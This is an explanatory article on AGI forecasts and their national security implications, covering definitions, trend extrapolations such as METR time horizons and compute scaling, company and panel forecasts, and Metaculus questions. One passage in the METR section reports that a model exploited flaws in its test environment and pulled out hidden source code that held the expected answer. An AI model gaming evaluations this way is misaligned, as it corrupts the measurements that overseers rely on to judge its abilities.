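# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence's national security consequences

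## What is being forecast, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its national security consequences cover when such systems will arrive and how they will affect war, deterrence and the balance of power between states. The forecasters include futurists, staff at companies that build AI, members of forecasting panels, and defence and intelligence analysts. Most of the public record is American because most of the public testimony comes from the United States.

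In December 2025 the United States Congress passed a law ordering the Pentagon to set up a committee of very senior officials to study which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it. The committee must report by 31 January 2027. The order is part of the annual defence bill, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces its text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to choose its own definition.

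### Definitions of AGI

A forecast of AGI could use any of many definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as a sign of AGI.

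Defence researchers use the loosest descriptions of AGI in the security debate. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He described AGI as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*), but did not specify which humans he meant or how wide the variety of tasks would be.

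Three months later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi defined AGI as "AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention", according to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Mitre treats independent action as something AGI might develop, and lists it among the dangers. Krishnamoorthi adds it to the definition, so anyone who accepts his definition and predicts AGI is also predicting machines that can act on their own.

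Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties of such AI: intellect at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; the use of every interface available to a person doing digital work; the ability to reason through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own; and control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The company summarizes these as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

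The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and the public about AI, gives the most exact definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two tests for a commercially available system. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. But a footnote in the same article describes AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

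The choice of definition matters a great deal. Suppose a system does legal research, programming, accounting and most other desk work about as well as a competent employee, runs for a week unsupervised, and costs ten times as much as the person it replaces.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Further conditions | Is the invented system AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre | Humans, unspecified | A wide variety of cognitive tasks | Yes |
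| Krishnamoorthi | Humans, unspecified | Acts without human intervention | Yes |
| Anthropic | Nobel Prize winners | Long solo tasks, all digital interfaces, control of physical equipment | No: competent, far from Nobel level |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation, cost cap | No: too weak and twice the permitted cost |

Neither of the two demanding definitions implies the other. A system could outperform nine in ten professionals at every office job without matching a Nobel laureate. Another could do prize-winning science and run the laboratory, but fail the institute's test because it was a poor court interpreter. A system with superhuman skill at breaking into computer networks and little else would meet none of the four definitions, though it might have more military effect than one that met them all.

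Part of the trouble is that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out. The institute's 90th percentile is one way of setting one. Another difficulty is how to combine uneven abilities into a single verdict. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average for letting strong subjects make up for weak ones, and proposes a family of stricter averages that allow less of this. For example, a hypothetical system that scored 90, 90 and 10 in three areas would have an ordinary average of about 63, a geometric mean of about 43 and a harmonic mean of about 25.

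*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition in the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, is both too strict and too lax. The question includes robotics, which lags behind, so a system could fail even if it could do remote office work. It also leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

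Companies have their own reasons for defining AGI as they do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls their definitions "political instruments" and contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on "economically valuable work" with Google DeepMind's on "most cognitive tasks". That description seems fair, though it applies equally to legislators' definitions.

### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its fullest early treatment in a 2014 book. Some security arguments depend on superintelligence and not on AGI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told the June 2025 House hearing that the United States was in two races with China. He said one was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage using AI tools, and the other, which he called "humanity against time", was towards superintelligence.

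The word "superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (the text is printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). For now the new term covers whatever the existing statute covers. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises that as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which would include a film-recommendation service. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The technology companies that signed a safety accord with Trump on the same day have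 adopted the term, but El Español's *Qué es la Superinteligencia* (2026) noted that none of them claims to have built superintelligence in the older sense.

The order covers agency reports, so the Pentagon committee's findings on AGI may well arrive with "Super Intelligence" standing for ordinary software.

### Medians and conditional forecasts

Forecasters usually give the date of AGI as a median, the year they judge AGI is as likely to arrive before as after. A panel's median is the middle answer, and any median can hide a lot of spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the total variation in forecasts.

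Some dates are also conditional, meaning they hold only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asked for the year if so. The median expert answered 80%, and 2050. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but half of 80% is only 40%. The date with even odds overall falls later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 75%. (This is rough, since it treats two group medians as one person's opinion.)

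### From a date to a military effect

A security forecast involves more than predicting when AGI will arrive. A prediction that AGI will let one country dominate another combines several claims: that a system will exist by a certain year, that it will have some militarily useful capability, that one country will have it far enough ahead of its rivals, and that this lead will let that country dominate. Any of them could be false even if the ones before it are true.

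Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Say there is a 40% chance that by 2035 an AGI exists that can break into military networks better than any human team. Say that, if it does, there is a 50% chance that one state has it a year before anyone else. And say that, if both of those hold, there is a 20% chance that the leading state can use it to disable a rival's forces. Then

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

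If the forecaster became almost certain about the date and the capability, and raised the 40% to 95%, the forecast would rise from 4% to 9.5%. Greater confidence about when AGI arrives could not raise it above 10%, because the other two probabilities multiply to 10%. Raising the chance of the military effect from 20% to 60% would increase the original forecast more, from 4% to 12%.

There is most evidence about when AGI will arrive and what it will be able to do, because researchers can measure what AI systems do now and extrapolate. There is less evidence about whether a lead would last and what a government could do with it, because the answers depend on rivals, institutions and war. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that it was "difficult, if not impossible"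 to predict how AI would develop, how people would adopt it and what the implications would be.

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. If a forecaster splits an event into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance, the product is about 11%, however likely the event really is. People forget that each step's probability should be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. For example, a state that has already built AGI might use it to speed up its own research, which would make a long lead more likely than it looked beforehand. The chain also covers only one route, so if AGI could disable a rival's forces in some other way, the probability of that route has to be estimated separately.

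Small risks also add up. Mitre's testimony names five security problems that AGI might cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of AGI and that each problem has a 10% chance of occurring if AGI exists, which gives each a 4% chance overall. If the problems are independent of one another once AGI exists, the chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Multiplying by the 40% chance of AGI gives an overall chance of about 16%, even though each problem is improbable on its own.

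### The four groups

No group of forecasters has expertise along the whole chain.

Futurists extrapolate trends and write scenarios. They include Bostrom and many independent writers and small research groups, who share no training. At their best, they work through consequences that more specialised people do not examine. They gain readers, donations and a hearing from policymakers when others believe them, and predicting a dramatic early date brings them attention years before anyone can check the prediction.

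Laboratory technologists build the systems and see unreleased models before outsiders do, which makes their views good evidence about capability but much weaker evidence about deterrence. They also have a large commercial stake. In the submission that defined powerful AI, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and rapid adoption of AI across the federal government, all of which would help an American AI company. It also said that developers like itself should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. That requirement would burden Anthropic, so the submission is not simply a sales pitch. Anthropic's forecast was firmer on its website than in the submission. In the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; on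 its website, it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

Forecasting panels collect probabilities from many people. The Forecasting Research Institute draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters are skilled at calibration, meaning that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Their reputation depends on accuracy, which is a better incentive than most, although a question about 2050 will not test that accuracy soon. Panels also have a selection problem, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of forecasts from their panel, which includes people from industry, fall far short of what laboratory leaders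 say about imminent superintelligence.

Defence and intelligence analysts study adversaries, military balances and how plans fail. Mitre spent over a decade at the Department of Defense on strategy, analysis and scenario development, according to the biography in NSI's notice for his talk, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). These analysts know most about the last link and tend to take the date from somebody else. Research institutes win work when governments take a threat seriously. RAND requires disclosures to guard against conflicts of interest, and Mitre's testimony includes a note that the opinions are his own, not those of RAND or its sponsors. Intelligence agencies have a different bias, since a missed attack harms them more than a false alarm.

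The groups making these forecasts overlap. Beall, for example, helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, co-founded a company working on the security of frontier models, and testified as head of government affairs for an advocacy group.

### Prediction and contingency

Defence analysts also plan for contingencies, and outsiders often mistake these plans for forecasts. Planners prepare for a contingency in case it arises, which is why armies keep plans for wars they do not expect to fight. A prediction is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, and events can count against it.

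Mitre's testimony is of the second kind. He called AGI "plausible", gave no date, and asked senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Mitre and Predd explain this approach in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They accept AGI as a "technically credible possibility" because assuming the opposite would leave the country without ideas on the day it arrived, "if it arrives". *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, likewise urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Neither document forecasts that AGI will arrive within five years.

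A weakness of this approach is that nobody can prepare for everything. Choosing to prepare for AGI over some other danger implies that its probability is not negligible, but "credible possibility" could mean 1% or 40%, and a committee dividing a budget needs to know which.

Even a low probability can justify some precautions. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 4% chance of happening (invented figures again), the expected loss is $40 billion, and a measure that halves the chance is worth up to $20 billion. This is a reason to buy better network defences or rehearse a crisis with allies, since those steps do little harm if AGI never comes. A 4% chance does not justify bombing a rival's data centres, because that would mean a war that might otherwise never have happened.

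## How do futurists and technologists arrive at a date for AGI?

A committee that needs a probability usually has to rely on a forecaster who has extrapolated a trend. Forecasters pick something that has grown steadily, such as the computing power that $1,000 buys or the length of the programming tasks that AI can finish. They decide what level would correspond to human ability, then calculate when the trend will reach it. Choosing the level is the hard part, because nobody has seen AGI and so nobody knows what level it would require.

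### Kurzweil and the price of computing

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who now works at Google, predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. He began with the brain's computing power. He counted 100 billion neurons, gave each about 1,000 connections, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

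Next he worked out when that much computing would become cheap. By his figures, $2,000 of neural-network chips could do 2 × 10⁹ such calculations per second in 1997, and he expected this to double every year. He estimated that the brain was ten million times faster, a speed the chips would reach after about 23 doublings, in 2020.

Kurzweil expected the cost of calculation to keep falling because it had done so since around 1900, through mechanical tabulators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that a new technology would take over whenever an old one reached its limits. He left the years from 2020 to 2029 for software, which he expected engineers to develop partly by scanning the brain and copying its methods.

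The hardware date depends more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's speed. If Kurzweil's estimate of that speed were 1,000 times too low, he would need ten more doublings, which would take ten years at his rate. With his original estimate, the 23 doublings would take until 2031 at 18 months each, or until 2043 at two years each.

Critics mostly reject the inference from computing power to intelligence. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software and neuroscience do not improve exponentially just because chips do, and that the brain gets harder to understand the more closely scientists look at it. They were right that hardware is not enough. A computer running for 30 years at Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed would do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to what the research institute Epoch AI estimates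 OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and GPT-4 could not do an ordinary office job. But Allen and Greaves also expected progress to depend on a better understanding of the brain, whereas engineers got capable language models by training large networks on text, without copying the brain in any detail.

In September 2025 Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House hearing that "current trend lines" suggested Kurzweil was "dead on", according to Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan*. The trend Hammond described at the hearing was the length of tasks AI can do. Kurzweil did not use that trend, so the fact that it points to a similar year is little evidence that his reasoning was sound.

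### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used earlier AI models rather than the brain as his point of comparison. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he measured progress in "effective compute", which is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A method that reaches the same test score with a tenth of the computing counts the same as a tenfold increase in chips.

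He estimated that from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and efficiency added another 1 to 2. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He put the underlying trend at about half an order of magnitude a year from each source, which adds up to a factor of about 10,000 over the four years to the end of 2027. His range for those years was three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about five, so he expected another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

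He also counted on "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to work through a problem. He could not express these gains in orders of magnitude, but much of his argument depends on them because they turn a chatbot into a remote worker that finishes projects. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Companies would then run millions of automated researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His military argument starts from this acceleration.

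The method applies only until about 2030, when Aschenbrenner expected the fast growth in spending on the largest training runs to end. That spending cannot keep growing tenfold every few years once it takes up a noticeable share of the national economy. His argument implies slower progress in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived by then.

The link between compute and performance has decent support. Hammond (2023), in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, called compute "a reliable proxy" for the performance of general models, citing work by David Owen at Epoch AI. He conceded, however, that dangerous capabilities do not necessarily scale with compute.

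The school comparison is much weaker. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the thermometer, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. The steps from preschooler to high-school student and from high-school student to professional researcher may look equal on a chart of school years, but there is no evidence that they need equal amounts of compute. Effective compute has a related problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it in their own models, but acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody can define it without first choosing a test on which two models count as equally capable.

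### METR's time horizons

Most of the recent forecasts use a trend produced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since it usually finishes several times faster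 than a person.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave four months as the possible faster doubling time.

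### Hammond's two doublings

At the September 2025 hearing, Hammond used these rates to forecast when AI agents would be doing day-long tasks (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). GPT-5 could do tasks that take engineers 2 hours 17 minutes. Two doublings would bring that to 9 hours 8 minutes, more than a full working day. At four to seven months per doubling, that would take 8 to 14 months, putting the date between May and November 2026.

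The arithmetic is right, and slightly cautious, since reaching eight hours takes only 1.8 doublings. But Hammond did not mention that the 2 hours 17 minutes was for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the result.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also re-measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, an increase of 0.6 of a doubling, though the model itself had not changed. The table applies Hammond's method to all three figures.

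| GPT-5's starting point | Doublings to 8 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 minutes (50% success, original tasks) | 1.8 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 214 minutes (50% success, new tasks) | 1.2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 25 minutes (80% success, original tasks) | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |

At 50% success, Hammond's forecast came true early. In February 2026, five months after he spoke, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it cut to about 12 in March after correcting a statistical error. Comparing the corrected figure with the original 137 minutes makes progress look faster than it was, because part of the difference comes from the new tasks. From 214 minutes to 12 hours is about 1.75 doublings in the six months after GPT-5's release, or one every three and a half months. That is still a little faster than Hammond's faster rate. (The 214 minutes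 dates from before the March correction, so the comparison is approximate.)

If the standard is 80% success, Hammond's prediction of day-long tasks had not yet come true when his forecast window opened. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and it chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and less clear standards of success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

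Time horizons have also become harder to measure. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it was using in May. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

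### From coding to automated research

A long time horizon in software is not AGI, so the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, connects the two through automated AI R&D, meaning AI systems that do the research and engineering behind the next AI systems with little or no human work. On this view, forecasters only need to know when AI will be good enough at building AI, because the automated researchers will then develop the other capabilities AGI requires faster than people would.

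AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, depicts AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its numerical forecasts are in appendices. One of the authors explains in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that the scenario ran faster than their median forecasts and close to their modes, the years they considered most likely, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. Readers often mistook the year in the title for the authors' central estimate. The story's details were less likely still, and Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its fictional AIs develop.

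The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts several times in 2026. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 struck him as so capable. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

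By August the team saw this as a serious weakness. Lifland and his co-authors wrote that they did not know what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially.

In August, for example, Kokotajlo estimated that AI's current uplift to programmers was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that the level for an automated coder was 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain, and changing it can move the forecast by about two years. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because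 programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement deserves only modest weight, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and the team admits that it may have unintentionally favoured its existing views. On 30 September he told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

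### The November revision

Six weeks later the project moved its dates much closer. Its members had read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

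In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, an outcome that had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would choose, on its own, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, will exist before 2028.

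| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
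| The project's full model, keeping only simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These five results draw heavily on data from one company, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The employees' estimates are especially poor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, and that METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

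The estimate of doubled speed is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate may be too high because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If that lower figure were right for Anthropic and AI still accounted for four-fifths of the extra speed, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, which is much less alarming than 1.7.

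Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave an important forecast resting on evidence that almost nobody can inspect.

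Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher was around 2030 until this report moved it to 2027. Since his forecast shifted three years in three months, it could shift back. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### The laboratory leaders' dates

The heads of AI companies rarely publish a calculation with their dates. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he still expected Nobel-level AI across many fields in 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

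OpenAI's most specific date is a target set by Sam Altman, to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards this. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies set targets partly to motivate staff and investors.

Amodei's date has received the closest outside scrutiny. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research tries to make Anthropic's prediction precise enough to test, sets out what would have to happen along the way, and concludes that the prediction will probably not come true. Redwood still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

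Hassabis said his date was later because fields such as chemistry are harder to automate than coding and mathematics. A computer can check the answer to a coding or mathematics problem, he said, but a chemist may have to run an experiment to find out whether a proposed compound works.

### Does the trend continue, and does it lead to general ability?

All these methods assume that a measured trend will continue and that it leads to general ability. METR sees no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

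*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, also gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and links the faster rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A company can quickly multiply the computing it uses for this training while the amount is small, but not once it is a large share of the company's total, so the post expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. However, when METR visited Anthropic, it found no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident of this.

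The assumption about general ability is more doubtful. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. Models kept improving exponentially on some work but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

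A test by the research firm SemiAnalysis had similar results the same month. It gave AI agents long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them. Every model scored zero in law (Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). Safety filters lowered some scores in cybersecurity and biology, but they do not explain the zeros in law.

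Forecasters who rely on automated AI R&D can reply that an AI researcher does not need to know any law. This is partly right, since much of AI research is easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. But deciding what to investigate is not easy to check, and designing evaluations, at which the models failed, is itself AI research. However, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

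How much this delays AGI depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the ratio is fairly stable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is widening every month, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google.

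Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do month-long tasks, about 167 working hours, and that its horizon on tests is now 16 hours and doubles every four months. The test horizon would reach a month in about 14 months. If the horizon on real work is always a third as long, it would reach a month in 20 months, which hardly changes the plans a government should make. If the real-work horizon starts at a third of the test horizon but doubles only every eight months, it would take 40 months.

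## How do forecasting panels and sceptics date it?

Most forecasting panels expect AGI later than the AI Futures Project and the laboratory leaders do. The panels' medians range from the early 2030s to the middle of the century, except for one of 2116. This spread partly reflects disagreement about how fast AI will progress, but much of it comes from how the organisers worded the questions, whom they asked and when.

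### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel in the summer of 2025 and plans to question the same people for three years. Murphy and colleagues describe a group of 339 experts, and the institute also questions about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the median expert's conditional forecasts by that 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two gives even odds by about 2057. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

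These products are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Here are three invented panellists:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's actual forecast is 27%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panellists surest of AGI also expected it soonest. Real panellists are probably closer to that than these three, since people who expect fast progress tend to give high answers to both questions, so 40% is a fair estimate.

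The question is also about what panellists will agree on. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and seven years of argument about whether it has arrived should answer 2052. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress, and at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected the error after readers pointed it out in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar describes, asked 169 forecasters when one person, Nick Bostrom, would believe that AGI existed.

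### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. One, by the user Anthony (2020), is about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore an old Atari game.

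The median forecast on Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was about two years away at four points between December 2024 and July 2026. In December 2024 the median was December 2026. It had moved to May 2027 by July 2025 and to April 2028 by April 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028.

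AI improved a great deal over those 19 months, so the question is a poor guide to capability. Its detailed conditions may be the reason. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, but companies train their models on huge amounts of web text and have no commercial reason to leave the exams out. Forecasters may therefore be predicting when somebody will choose to meet the conditions.

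The "first general" question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is harder. Its conditions include assembling a model car and passing a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these conditions for a play-money betting market. The median forecast on Metaculus was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 at the end of October 2025, and October 2032 in July 2026.

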